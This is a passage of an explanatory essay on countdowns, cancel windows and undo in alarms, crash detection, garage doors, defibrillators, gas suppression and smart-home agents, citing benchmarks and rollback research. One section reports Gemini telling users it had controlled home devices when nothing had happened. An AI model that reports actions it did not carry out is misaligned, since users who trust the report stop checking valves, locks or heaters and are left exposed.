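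A voluntary American standard called CP-01 is meant to reduce these false alarms. It covers the control panel, which reads the sensors and contacts a monitoring company. The company usually phones the owner, and calls the police if nobody answers or whoever answers gives the wrong password.

Suppose a homeowner comes back with both hands full of shopping and opens the front door while the alarm is on. The public draft of the current edition, the Security Industry Association's *Security System Standard* (2019), gives this sequence with its default settings:

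| Time since the door opened | What the alarm does | What happens if the homeowner enters the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 seconds ("entry delay") | beeps as a reminder | the alarm switches off |
| 30 to 60 seconds ("abort window") | sounds the siren | the siren stops, and no alarm signal goes out |
| From 60 seconds, for at least five minutes ("cancel window") | sends the alarm signal | the panel sends a second signal telling the company to disregard the first |

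A sensor on a bedroom window usually has no entry delay. When it trips, the siren starts at once, and the homeowner has only 30 seconds to cancel the alarm before the signal goes out.

The alarm industry's terms differ confusingly from those used so far. Its "abort window" is a cancel window, because the signal never leaves the house. Its "cancel window" opens after the signal has gone, so it is an undo window, and a second signal compensates for the first. If the company has already called the police, somebody has to call them again.

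Installers can shorten the abort window or lengthen it to up to 45 seconds. The draft's annexes still mention 60 seconds, but its table of requirements gives 45. DSC's *Installation manual*, for panels certified to the 2014 edition, and Bosch's *Required settings for B6512/B5512/B4512/B3512 control panels for SIA Compliance*, from November 2019, also allow up to 45. The entry delay and the abort window together should not exceed one minute, so a homeowner who wants 45 seconds to reach the keypad gets at most 15 seconds of siren before the signal goes out.

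Some smaller details are worth copying in software. The keypad goes quiet at the first digit of the code, which presumably helps a flustered person type the rest, and sounds again if the code is wrong. By default, the panel announces whether it stopped the alarm before sending it or sent a cancellation afterwards. Gmail is less helpful because it shows "Message sent" before it has sent the message.

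### Alarms that don't wait

The abort window is for burglary sensors. The standard doesn't require one for fire, carbon monoxide, gas and similar life-safety sensors, because a family asleep in a smoky house can't be expected to respond to a countdown and may not have 30 seconds to wait.

An installer can set a fire alarm panel to delay the alarm while it resets a tripped smoke detector and waits to see whether the detector trips again. This checks for a false alarm without needing anyone to be awake. The option is off by default.

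When a person raises the alarm by hand, the standard requires a "double action" instead of a countdown. This could be pressing two separated buttons at once, lifting a cover and then pressing a button, or tapping an emergency icon and choosing the type of emergency from a second menu. The double action is close to up-front confirmation, but it takes about a second and the person confirming is the one who wants the alarm raised.

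Holding down a single button doesn't meet the standard. An earlier edition removed that option, according to Dark Reading's *American National Standard details design features for security system control panels*. A cushion or an elbow can hold down one button for several seconds but is much less likely to lift a cover first.

The 2019 draft also provides for sensors that send their signal to the owner's phone. The owner can forward the signal to the monitoring company with a request for help or withhold it, which lets an owner at work stop a false alarm. If the owner does neither before the abort window ends, the panel sends the signal as usual, so a missed message doesn't leave the house unprotected.

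### Whether the windows reduce false alarms

A cancel window is nearly ideal for a homeowner who has set off the alarm by accident. They are usually a few steps from the keypad, can't miss the siren, and know at once that there is no burglar. A real burglar would hear the siren too, but couldn't cancel the alarm without knowing the code.

But that covers only some false alarms. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a British study in which user error caused about half of all activations. If a faulty sensor sets off the siren in an empty house, it may disturb the neighbours for 30 seconds, but they can't enter the code.

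The best available figures come from Phoenix, Arizona, in about 2004. SDM's *A United Voice* reports that 80 new systems with CP-01 panels from one dealer averaged 0.459 alarms each in their first year, compared with 0.74 for other registered systems in the city. That is 38% lower, or about 37 alarms in total instead of the 59 expected at the city's average. The dealer also replaced the panels of 18 customers with frequent false alarms, and their average fell from 2.765 to 0.647.

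The second drop is larger but less convincing. The dealer picked those customers because their results had been unusually bad, so some of them would probably have improved anyway. In the first comparison, the new systems also differed from the others in age, installer and perhaps training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the abort window. The dealer mostly credited another CP-01 feature, which restarts the exit countdown when someone who has just set the alarm goes back inside.

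The industry has made much bigger claims. According to the announcement *Security Industry Association Releases the Latest Version of False Alarm Reduction Standard* (Spaces4Learning, 2014), CP-01 panels have reduced false alarms in municipalities "by as much as 90 percent". That is the best case, and the figure again covers the whole panel.

The share of alarm calls that are false has hardly moved. Motorola Solutions' *Cleveland and Chagrin Valley dispatch cut routine alarm calls* (2026) still puts it at 96%. But this share is a poor measure of the standard's effect, because it stays high even when many false calls are prevented. If 96 of every 100 calls are false and a new panel prevents half of those, 48 false calls and four real ones remain, and 92% are still false. Alarms per system, as in the Phoenix figures, are much more informative. The 96% does count against the idea that false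 alarms have fallen by 90% everywhere, since that would bring the share down to about 71% unless real burglaries had become much rarer too.

Alarm companies have reported clearer results from calling a second phone number. Traditionally, the monitoring company called only the house. SDM describes how Vector Security, a large American dealer, began also calling a second number, such as the owner's mobile phone, before asking for the police. With this change, 49% of the signals that would previously have led to a police visit no longer did. Over 18 months, false alarms at another company, Alarm Detection Systems, fell from about 50 a day to about 40 while it gained customers. Its president attributed three quarters of the drop to the second call.

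These are the companies' own figures, and cancelling a visit isn't always right, because an owner at work may wrongly assume that the cleaner set off the alarm. Still, when nobody is home to hear the siren, a second call raises r, the cost model's term for the chance that the notice reaches someone able to act.

The abort window also has a drawback, since it gives a burglar another 30 seconds before the panel alerts anyone outside the house. A burglar who finds and smashes the panel in that time may stop the signal altogether. An industry spokesman quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control* called the delay one of the two most controversial parts of CP-01. Montgomery County's *Alarm System Installation Standards* require CP-01 panels in new installations, but the alarm company Surety has switched off the delay on one popular panel for customers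 who joined after December 12, 2019, according to its *What is Dialer Delay?*

### Crash calls from the ski slopes

Apple introduced crash detection in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and that year's new Apple Watches. When the device detects what looks like a severe car crash, it shows an alert and gives the owner ten seconds to respond, according to MacRumors. If the owner doesn't respond, it sounds an alarm and vibrates during a second ten-second countdown. If there is still no response, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message saying that the owner has been in a severe crash and isn't responding.

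The reasoning is much like that for the burglar alarm. A driver who is fine will hear the warning and cancel the call. Asking for confirmation would defeat the purpose, because the people in most danger, such as an unconscious driver, need the call to go through but couldn't confirm it.

A tumble on a ski slope can produce sensor readings that resemble those of a car crash. As the ski season got under way, automatic crash notifications to dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski areas, rose from 111 in November 2022 to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* reports that there were 71 over one weekend in December, and that none involved an emergency.

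Any skier who saw the message would have known it was wrong, since they had not been in a car crash, and twenty seconds was plenty of time to respond. But their phones were deep in the pockets of thick clothing, and many skiers did not know the feature existed, so they had no reason to check the phone after a fall. In the cost model, F was close to 1 and r was close to 0 for the people whose calls went through.

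The dispatchers then called the skiers back, but often nobody answered because the call went to the same phone in the same pocket. When two safeguards depend on one device, a problem that defeats the first will probably defeat the second. An alarm company's second call works better because it goes to a different phone and often a different person.

If a skier didn't answer, ski patrol had to go and look. In Cook County, Minnesota, which usually has one dispatcher on duty, the sheriff estimated that 155 false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. Even if only one such call in a thousand saved a life, that would be just under 200 hours of work for each life saved, which many people would consider worthwhile. But the calls are concentrated on busy ski days, when they may delay help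 for someone with a real emergency.

The false calls also affected how dispatchers treated later ones. Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's dispatch centre, said her team was becoming somewhat desensitised. In Grand County, dispatchers often screened the automated calls and didn't call back unless something else suggested trouble. Because the devices counted down instead of asking a question, the people who became habituated were emergency dispatchers rather than skiers, which is worse. Some of the calls are real, such as those from two phones in Vail that reported the same car crash.

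Apple adjusted the detection in late 2022 with iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2. The company had told Summit County's sheriff that an update would reduce the calls, but the sheriff told The Colorado Sun, in a story KUNC republished, that the numbers hadn't changed. The January total was the highest of the three months, though more people were skiing by then, more may have owned the new phones, and some hadn't installed the update. Apple sent four people to watch the dispatchers and promised further changes in a later release. All these counts come from the feature's first winter, so they show how the original version failed but don't measure how well later versions work.

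Dispatchers suggested that skiers turn the feature off on the slopes, but then they have to remember to turn it on again for the drive home, which is what it was designed for. Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, had a better idea. He wanted the phone to cancel the call if it detected that the owner was up and moving again. A skier who has resumed skiing has answered the question "are you all right?" without touching the phone. (Someone dazed by a head injury may also get up and move, so the phone would need to distinguish the two.)

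### Warning the person under the garage door

In the examples so far, the device warns the person who would cancel a false alarm, but under American rules, garage doors warn someone else.

A person who closes a garage door with a wall button can normally see whether a child or a car is in the way. A person who closes it with a phone may be at the office or across the continent, as Matias, of the door-opener company Genie, pointed out in a 2020 trade article. A timer that closes the door after an hour may also do so when nobody is watching. The rules call both cases "unattended operation".

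The federal rule 16 CFR 1211.14, reprinted in LegalFix's *Unattended operation requirements*, allows a garage door to close unattended only if an alarm sounds and a light flashes in the garage for at least five seconds before the door moves. If anyone presses the wall control, a remote control or a keypad during those five seconds, the door must not start closing. Once the door is moving, pressing any of these controls must stop it.

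The warning before the door closes is for whoever is standing in the doorway. That person may not know that anyone gave a command, but they can see what is in the way, and they are the one who would get hurt. The warning doesn't help the person who tapped "close" on a phone, who can't hear it and already knows the door is about to close.

People in the way can also step aside instead of cancelling the action. This is quicker than finding the wall control and requires no knowledge of how the system works. Five seconds is short for weighing a decision but long enough for most people to move a few feet. The delay doesn't protect a toddler who is drawn to the flashing light, or a bicycle left in the way.

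The rule therefore also requires *entrapment protection*, which includes a mechanism that detects an obstruction and reverses the door, backed up by a device such as a light beam across the opening or a sensor on the door's edge. These keep working after the five seconds, so they also protect a child who runs in when the door is halfway down. If an obstruction reverses the door, the remote user gets one more attempt. After two attempts, the system ignores further unattended commands until someone uses an ordinary control. Matias explains that this stops a distant user from repeatedly sending the door down onto whatever is blocking it.

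An add-on controller that uses a separate siren or light must also check that both are connected and working before it moves the door. Few software countdowns make a comparable check, such as confirming that the notification appeared on somebody's screen before the countdown starts.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015) proposed adding these requirements to federal law. They came from an industry standard that, according to industry representatives, all known manufacturers already followed. The Commission's staff concluded that the wider set of revisions would probably reduce the risk of children getting trapped. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but not a measurement of how many accidents the five-second warning has prevented. Comparing injuries before and after the federal rule wouldn't provide that measurement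 either, because manufacturers adopted the requirements before they became law.

The warning also applies only to closing, since the rule aims to prevent the door from crushing someone. Opening a garage by phone creates a different danger: the wrong person may walk in, and five seconds of beeping inside an empty garage would do little to prevent that.

### Holding off a shock

A wearable defibrillator uses a cancel window in a more demanding situation. Doctors prescribe it to people at risk of a sudden, deadly heart rhythm. The patient wears a vest with sensors, and if the sensors detect such a rhythm, the device prepares to deliver a shock that could restore a normal heartbeat.

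Before delivering a shock, a wearable defibrillator warns the patient, typically with vibration, a siren and a spoken message. A patient who is awake can hold down buttons to delay the shock. If the patient faints, they release the buttons and the device delivers the shock.

The device vibrates against the skin, so its warning is much harder to miss than one from a phone in a ski jacket. Holding the buttons also shows that the patient is conscious. A person in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds, so someone who keeps pressing almost certainly doesn't need a shock yet. A single tap on "Cancel" would be less safe, because the patient could tap it and then collapse.

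A frightened patient who is conscious may still forget the buttons and receive a painful, unnecessary shock. A well-meaning relative might hold the buttons down for a patient who has collapsed and block a lifesaving shock. Patients and their families therefore need to learn that only the patient should press the buttons.

A low rate of unnecessary shocks wouldn't show that the window works, since the sensors might make few errors. To judge the window, researchers need to count the false detections, the unnecessary shocks that patients held off, and the patients who held off a shock they needed. The same three counts would be useful for any countdown, including an AI agent's.

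### Releasing gas into a room

Some server rooms and archives use gas to put out fires, because water would ruin the contents. In a common design, the system waits until two detectors have sensed a fire, sounds an alarm, counts down for perhaps 30 seconds and then releases the gas. An abort switch near the exit lets someone delay the release, often only for as long as they keep pressing it.

The countdown before a fire-suppression system releases its gas gives people time to leave and time to stop a false alarm. Time to leave matters most when the gas is carbon dioxide, because the concentration that puts out a fire can also kill anyone in the room. The two purposes conflict because a person holding the abort switch isn't leaving, and they may be wrong to think there is no fire.

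Letting go of the switch does not mean the same as letting go of a defibrillator's buttons. The person may have left safely, in which case the gas should be released, or may have collapsed beside the switch, in which case the gas could kill them. Changing the countdown setting cannot make it possible to tell which has happened.

For this reason, people who work in rooms protected by carbon dioxide need more than a chance to cancel the release during the countdown. A technician can close a valve on the gas pipe before going in and reopen it after leaving. While the valve is shut, the gas stays in its cylinders even if a detector is triggered and the countdown runs out. The room is less well protected against fire during that time, so someone has to watch for fire and someone has to remember to reopen the valve.

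### What silence means

All five devices act if nobody objects, but a lack of objection is much better evidence in some cases than in others.

| Device | Who gets the warning | Why they might not respond | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm | anyone in or near the house | they are a burglar, or the house is empty | the monitoring company gets the signal |
| Crash detection | the phone's owner | they are badly hurt, or the phone is in a pocket | the phone calls the emergency services |
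| Garage door | anyone in the garage | the garage is empty, or they are too young to understand | the door closes, unless a sensor detects an obstruction |
| Wearable defibrillator | the patient | they have fainted, or they panic | the device delivers a shock |
| Gas fire suppression | anyone in the room | they have left, or they have collapsed | the system releases the gas |

With each of these devices, a user might let the countdown run out for the reason its designers expected, or for another reason that makes the action a mistake. A countdown works well when the second reason is rare.

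How much a countdown helps depends on how often people cancel false alarms. Suppose a device starts 100 countdowns, five for real emergencies and 95 for false alarms, and nobody cancels the real ones. If people cancel 90% of the false alarms, 9.5 remain, and about one in three uncancelled alarms is real. If people cancel only 10%, 85.5 remain, and about one in 18 is real, which is barely better than the one in 20 at the start. In that case, the delay provides almost no information about which alarms are real.

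The homeowner at the keypad is close to the first case and the skier to the second. Someone supervising an AI agent could be in either. If they are watching the screen and understand the command, letting the countdown run out is some evidence that the command is fine. It is no evidence if they have gone to lunch, because they would not be there to cancel even a disastrous command.

A program could try to find out whether anyone has seen the countdown, for example by checking whether anyone has used the keyboard or opened the notice in the last minute. If nobody has, it can wait, contact a second person, or choose the option that would do less harm if wrong. For a suspected car crash, that means making the call, because someone may die if a crash is missed, while a false call takes up about 12 minutes of a dispatcher's time. For an agent about to delete a folder or unlock a door while its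 owner is out, it usually means waiting until the owner returns.

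## Unlocking doors, opening valves and starting heaters

Once an agent has unlocked a door, the owner can no longer cancel the action and can only try to reverse it. For a physical device, "undo" can mean withdrawing the *command* before the device acts on it, so that the bolt never moves. It can also mean restoring the device's *setting* by locking the door again, or restoring the *state of the world*, so that nobody is in the house who wasn't there before.

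Restoring the setting is usually enough for a deleted file, but physical devices change things that they don't control:

| Action | Setting after a reversal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | locked | anyone who has come in |
| Open a water valve | closed | the water on the floor |
| Open a gas valve | closed | the gas in the room |
| Start a heater | off | stored heat, and any fire |
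| Switch on a lamp | off | almost nothing |

An app usually shows only a device's current setting. If an owner unlocks a door by mistake and then relocks it, the screen shows "Locked" again, even if a stranger came in while it was unlocked. The door may not even be closed, since some locks can extend the bolt while the door is ajar.

### How quickly each action does harm

How long an unlocked door stays harmless depends on why it was unlocked. If a faulty routine unlocks it at three in the morning on a quiet street, hours may pass before anyone tries the handle, and relocking it will probably prevent any harm. If a stranger on the doorstep has talked an agent into unlocking it, the stranger will be inside within seconds. Relocking the door then does little good and may slow down whoever comes to help.

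An open water valve does a little more harm every minute. At 15 litres a minute, someone who closes it after one minute has 15 litres to mop up. After 20 minutes there are 300 litres, enough to cover a 20-square-metre floor to a depth of 1.5 centimetres if none drains away.

The worst losses come from notices that nobody sees. Suppose the owner sees nine notices in ten and closes the valve within five minutes each time, which limits the spill to 75 litres. The owner misses the tenth and finds the water after an eight-hour working day, when 7,200 litres have run out. The average spill is 787.5 litres, and the missed notices account for 720 of those. If the owner responded in one minute instead of five, the average would fall by only 54 litres. A valve that closed by itself after half an hour would reduce the average to 112.5 litres.

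Gas is worse because it stays dangerous after the leak stops. Natural gas can ignite when it makes up roughly 5 to 15% of the air. If an open pipe releases two cubic metres an hour into an unventilated kitchen of 30 cubic metres, the room as a whole reaches 5% after 45 minutes, and the air near the pipe reaches it much sooner. Closing the valve stops the concentration from rising, but somebody still has to let the gas out. An agent that switches on an extractor fan to clear the gas could ignite it, because switching on the fan can create a spark.

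A heater may run for hours without harm, or it may set fire to a coat left on it. Switching it off before the coat catches fire usually prevents the fire, but not always, because the hot element takes time to cool. Once the coat is burning, switching off the heater does not put it out.

### Reaching the device in time

A reversal also takes time to reach the device. In *Transactuations*, Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) timed commands to four household devices. The door lock, which most needs a fast reversal, was the slowest. Across 100 trials, it took an average of 3.6 seconds to respond and as long as 9.8, while a bulb, a power strip and a smart plug averaged about 0.7 seconds.

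The lock may also reject the undo command. Karanika, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RASC*, note that some devices queue new commands while they are busy, but others, including locks made by Nuki, reject them. If a user taps "Undo" while such a lock is still opening, the program has to detect the rejection and send the command again. Otherwise the door stays unlocked even though the user pressed the button in time.

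To undo a command properly, a program has to track how far the device has got with it. Karanika and colleagues distinguish between replies confirming that the device has received a command, started it, or finished it. Many commercial smart homes send a reply on receipt and update the device's status later. Until the program receives confirmation that the action has started, it can't determine whether it can still cancel the command or must send another to reverse it.

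Their system, Rascal, provides all three replies without changes to the devices. It often has to check a device's state repeatedly, because at least 30% of the manufacturers they sampled offered no way for the device to report a change unprompted. In tests based on recorded action times, it detected that an action had finished within 2 to 16 seconds in over 90% of cases. A 16-second delay is long enough for four more litres of water to flow through a valve or for someone to walk in through a front door.

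### What can go wrong during a countdown

A countdown avoids these problems if someone cancels before the device moves. But a phone notification at three in the morning won't wake most people, whereas the burglar alarm and the garage door in the previous section make a noise where the affected people are. A smart lock that counts down silently and notifies only the owner's phone gives a sleeping tenant no chance to object.

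The cancel command may also depend on a connection that has failed. TechRadar's *Have your Google Home smart lights stopped working?* describes a fault that left people unable to control lights and other devices through the Google Home app. Anyone who lost the connection during a countdown could not have used that app to stop it, although TechRadar expected the manufacturers' own apps to keep working.

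What happens next depends on where the timer runs. For a heater in a home that loses its internet connection, there are four cases:

| | A remote server keeps the timer | The heater keeps the timer |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown before the heater starts | the heater stays off | the heater starts, and nobody can cancel remotely |
| Timer that switches the heater off | the heater stays on | the heater switches off |

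The timer that switches a heater off should be in the heater itself. A delayed start is safer if it goes ahead only while the heater can still receive a cancel command. Keeping control inside the home also helps. Trimananda, Younis and colleagues (2020) built Fidelius, a system that lets people keep controlling their devices locally when the cloud connection is lost.

Even with a perfect connection, the room may change while the command waits. Suppose someone leaving for work at nine asks an agent to preheat the oven at five. At noon, someone else in the household stores a plastic tray in the oven. Preheating it at five is now dangerous, even though the command was safe when it was given.

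The risk of such a *stale command* grows with the delay. If something relevant changes once a day on average, at random times, the chance of a change is about one in 8,600 during a ten-second cancel window and about 28% during an eight-hour one.

The program should therefore check the conditions again just before it acts, since a check at nine would not show the state of the oven at five. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, describe a checker for home agents that confirms that the room exists, that the device is in it, and that the device can do what the agent wants. They acknowledge that this depends on how fresh the information about the home is.

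Their checker also targets impossible commands, and the oven command is possible at both times. Detecting the tray would require a camera or a person looking inside. A program can recheck only what its sensors measure, so for an oven or a portable heater, the most useful check may be whether anyone is in the room.

### When waiting does the damage

A 30-second delay in unlocking a door can also hurt people, for example when a parent is locked out while a toddler is alone in the bath, or when a paramedic's patient has collapsed inside. If a pipe is leaking 15 litres a minute, a 30-second countdown before the valve closes adds 7.5 litres to the flood.

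Delaying only the dangerous action works most of the time, so that opening a valve has a countdown and closing it doesn't. But which action is safe can depend on what else is happening. Sengupta and colleagues mention research on homes where a leak detector shuts off the water while a smoke detector is turning on the fire sprinklers. Similarly, unlocking a door, which is risky on an ordinary night, may save a life during a fire.

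A system could skip the countdown when a smoke alarm is sounding, or let a person at the door override it. But an intruder could fake the conditions for either exception, and an impatient homeowner may learn to claim an emergency. A door that opens with an ordinary key avoids much of this problem because the person outside can bypass the software.

### Rolling back a house

Two research systems are attempts to apply database transactions to household devices, so that a group of changes either all happen or all fail. They handle the physical world quite differently.

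*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for managing *routines*, which are sequences of commands such as "close the window, then switch on the air conditioning". If the air conditioner failed, the window would normally stay shut and the house would get hot. SafeHome instead aborts the routine and sends each affected device a command to return to its earlier setting, so the window reopens. The owner can mark some commands as optional so that their failure doesn't abort the routine.

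SafeHome records which routines have used each device and in what order. If another routine has used the lamp since, SafeHome leaves the newer setting in place. This avoids one problem with restoring old values in a shared database. SafeHome may still miss a change someone makes with a wall switch, because it can work out a device's status from its own record without checking the device.

Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that some commands are physically impossible to undo, such as running the sprinklers for 15 minutes or sounding an alarm. In these cases, SafeHome returns the device to its earlier setting or runs an "undo handler" that the user has written, but the lawn is still wet and the neighbours have already been woken. Ahsan and colleagues describe such commands as a small fraction of the total, which is probably true, but they could cause most of the harm.

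Sengupta and colleagues decided not to roll devices back. They had examined 182 smart home apps and found that 99 could misbehave if a device or sensor failed. One security app sent a command to sound the alarm and then recorded that the alarm was on. If radio interference blocked the command, the record was wrong, and the app would not try again when it next detected the intruder. They quote a customer whose system logged burglars moving around the house during a holiday but never sounded the alarm.

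Their system, Relacs, runs in three stages:

1. It checks that the sensor readings are recent enough. A developer might require a reading from within five seconds of the event that triggered the app.
2. It runs the app's logic without sending anything to the devices, and resolves any conflicts with other apps.
3. It sends the commands and waits for the devices to confirm them. If too few do, it restores the app's own records to their earlier values and runs whatever code the developer has written for failures, such as a warning to the owner.

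The middle stage resembles the outbox and shadow copies that newer systems use for AI agents. After that stage, Relacs corrects its records to match the actual state of the devices, whereas SafeHome changes the devices to fit the plan.

The difference matters when a routine only partly succeeds. Suppose a bedtime routine locks three outside doors and the third lock jams. If all three commands are compulsory, SafeHome aborts the routine and returns the other two doors to their earlier setting, which unlocks them. Under Relacs, the two doors stay locked, and the app doesn't record the house as secure. Leaving the doors locked is clearly better. But if a routine opens three garden valves and the third jams, SafeHome closes the other two, while Relacs leaves them open unless the developer has planned for the failure.

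A rollback is itself a physical action. Returning to the earlier setting could mean unlocking a door or restarting a heater in an empty room, so a designer using either system has to decide in advance which setting is safest. SafeHome's optional commands and undo handlers make this possible, but the owner has to think of it.

### What the two systems measured

Ahsan and colleagues tested SafeHome mostly by emulation, with scenarios based partly on records from three real homes. In one scenario, four family members started 29 routines on 31 devices over 25 minutes. SafeHome's most relaxed mode, which lets routines overlap as long as the house ends up in a consistent state, took at most about 23% longer than running every command immediately. When the researchers made a quarter of the devices fail, that mode aborted more routines than stricter modes but rolled back the smallest share of the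 commands in those routines. Running one routine at a time rolled back up to half the commands in an aborted routine.

Relacs made ten apps about 1.5 times slower on average. Much of the delay came from the cloud service it ran on rather than from the devices. It also saved programmers a lot of work. An app that controls ventilation fans took 26 lines, compared with 152 when the researchers handled failures by hand. The devices were again simulated, but with response times measured on real ones. If a device's confirmation gets lost, Relacs can wrongly record that a command failed.

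These figures show that transactions are fast enough for a home. They don't show whether people benefit from being able to undo actions, because both systems roll back only after a technical failure. If an agent unlocks the wrong door and the lock works properly, neither system detects a problem, so a person has to notice the mistake.

### Agents that set timers

People increasingly ask AI agents to run their homes, and many of their requests involve a delay. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models in a simulated home where temperature, humidity and light respond gradually to the devices. Scheduling was the hardest part. GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models in the test, carried out 86% of feasible requests to control a device directly, but only 60% of requests to do something at a set time, 72% to act when another device finished, and 56% to coordinate several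 devices.

Seo and colleagues attribute part of the gap to feedback. When an agent sends a direct command that doesn't work, it gets an error message and can try again. Over 40% of the successful direct-control tasks they analysed involved such a recovery. When the agent schedules a command, the simulator confirms only that the schedule exists, and the agent is not notified if the command later fails. The researchers designed it this way to match real smart homes, where conditions can change before a command runs, so nobody can fully check it in advance.

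Asking an agent to review its own schedule barely helped. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its errors when it had to wait for another device, and from none when it had to coordinate several devices. When the simulator immediately reported that commands had failed, the agent recovered 55 to 67% of the time. Such feedback would be useful for a lamp but may come too late for a heater that should have switched off an hour ago.

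Newer models do better, but scheduling is still a weak point. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 household tasks. The best score on scheduled and triggered rules was about 71%, while the best model averaged about 85% overall. The strongest models now available came out after these results and may have narrowed the gap.

Shut-off timers are worth keeping in the device even if agents are good at scheduling. An agent watering the garden for 15 minutes can send one command to open the valve and another to close it later, or a single command to open it for 15 minutes. With two commands, the valve stays open if the agent miscalculates the time, crashes, or loses its connection. A better model would miscalculate less often, but it still couldn't send the second command without a connection. A single command gives the device the duration at the start, so it can close the valve without further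 contact from the agent.

Agents can also be too slow to stop something that is already going wrong. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 took an average of 79 seconds to complete a feasible direct-control task, long enough for an open valve to release about 20 litres. GPT-4.1 took 23 seconds, in which the valve would release just under six litres. The user needs a stop button that sends the command straight to the valve, for much the same reason that Summer Yue needed one for her email.

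### Reports of actions that never happened

Post-hoc notification works only if the notice is true. In September 2026, dozens of smartwatch users complained on Reddit that Google's assistant, Gemini, had stopped controlling their homes. According to Android Authority's *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (2026), Gemini told them it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened. The original poster reported the problem with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. The same commands worked from a phone or a smart speaker.

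*Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google later said it had fixed the fault. By then, some drivers had found that Gemini was refusing to control their homes from the car. A refusal is annoying but much safer than a false report, because the driver knows that the air conditioning is still off and can try something else.

SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* gives another example besides the watch fault. When the reviewer asked Gemini to turn on the lights, nothing happened about a quarter of the time, and Gemini often reported that it had succeeded. This is one person's estimate for one home, and neither it nor the Reddit complaints can establish a general failure rate.

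Nobody in these accounts came to harm, and a person standing in a dark room can see that the lamp is off. A false report matters more when the user is elsewhere. Someone at the office who asks an assistant to close a valve, and is wrongly told that it is closed, will stop worrying about it. This is worse than getting no report, because the user won't look for another way to close the valve.

The notice should therefore come from the device rather than from the agent's account of what it did. A lock could report the position of its bolt, and a flow meter could show that the water has stopped. Even a reading from the home's control system needs care, because Karanika and colleagues explain that the system can't check the current status of some very old devices and treats the last command as successful.

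Google has warned users not to rely on Gemini for requests that could cause injury if they "fail to start or stop" (help text quoted in Willison, 2024). At the time, the Gemini extension for Google Home couldn't perform some actions on locks, gates and garage doors, and directed users to the Home app instead.

### Fires from bumped knobs

The best-documented cases of heaters being turned on by accident involve kitchen ranges, not AI agents. In August 2024, Samsung recalled more than 1.12 million electric ranges because people or pets could turn the front-mounted knobs by bumping into them. According to Fortune (2024), Samsung had received over 300 reports of this since 2013, and the ranges had been involved in about 250 fires. At least 18 of the fires caused extensive property damage.

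LG recalled about 500,000 ranges for the same reason six months later. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had at least 86 reports of unintended activation, and the ranges had been involved in more than 28 fires (*LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard*, 2025). At least eight people had minor injuries. The remedy was a free label reminding owners to use the control lock.

CBS News reports that the CPSC knew of 338 accidental activations of ranges and cooktops from ten manufacturers between 2018 and May 2024. Two of these incidents were fatal, and 31 led to other injuries. The incidents involved both gas and electric models.

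These cases show that a heater can start a fire when nobody knows it is on. An undo button would have been little use, since every range already has a knob that turns it off. The owners needed a notice that the range was on, but they got none when, for example, a dog turned the knob.

The figures don't show how often this happens, however. The CPSC's total averages about 53 incidents a year in a country with well over a hundred million households, but a person who bumps a knob, smells something hot and turns it off has no reason to tell anyone. Fires are much more likely to be counted. Dividing Samsung's fires by its reports would suggest that roughly four in five accidental activations end in a fire, while the same calculation for LG gives about one in three. The ranges probably don't differ that much, so the ratios likely reflect mainly which incidents people report.

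The figures also don't measure how often software starts a heater by mistake. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) covers the nearest case, a recall of about 512,500 app-controlled space heaters. The companies had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. In tests, the heaters didn't meet a voluntary safety standard, and the CPSC linked the fire risk to their wireless control features. But the recall notice doesn't describe any heater switching itself on or carrying out a command that someone regretted.

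There seems to be no comparable public count of smart locks that opened by mistake. Even a careful count would miss many cases because, unlike a fire, a door that unlocks at night and locks again before morning may go unnoticed.

### Lights, blinds and thermostats

Most of what people ask a smart home to do is far less dangerous. In May 2026, Google promoted an update with the example of a single request to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast. Undo suits all of these actions because the person is usually in the room, notices an error at once and can reverse it before it matters. Asking for confirmation would make little sense, because answering would take longer than correcting the lights.

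Such errors are usually mild, as a fault in August 2026 shows. Some smart lights of several brands turned on without any command from their owners, in homes that used Google Home on Apple devices (Android Authority, *Google Home's rogue smart light problem should now be fixed*, 2026). For most owners, switching the lights off again would have undone nearly all the effects apart from lost sleep, but the same fault in space heaters would have been an emergency.

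A mistaken thermostat change is easy to correct for a different reason, which is that a room takes many minutes to warm up. Someone who raises the setting by two degrees and changes it back after five minutes has hardly altered the temperature. The delay works as an undo window without any added software. Blinds take only a few seconds to move, but the user can usually move them back just as easily.

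Even with these devices, undoing a command does not always undo its effects. A light can wake a baby, and raising the blinds while someone is dressing exposes them at once. Switching off the heating for an hour in October is trivial, but leaving it off for a week in January can freeze the pipes, and turning it back on will not repair them. A program that sorts commands by type of device would treat both heating changes alike, so it also needs to consider the size of the change, the weather and whether anyone is home.

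Requests that combine several actions make this harder. If a user adds "and unlock the front door" to a request about blinds, lights and a podcast, a single "Undo" button would appear to cover all four. It could restore the room almost perfectly but relock the door after someone had already come in.

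## Rules and product designs for locks, valves and heaters

An assistant may lower the blinds, dim the lights and start a podcast on request, but not unlock the front door. Google's Gemini phone app can switch lights even while the phone is locked, but it opens the separate Google Home app for a lock, according to 9to5Google. Engineers have made similar exceptions for valves and heaters. Their standards and manuals seldom give the number of accidents a design prevents, but they do record what manufacturers chose when no later command could repair the damage. Most of these designs set a condition for starting the action but keep it easy to stop.

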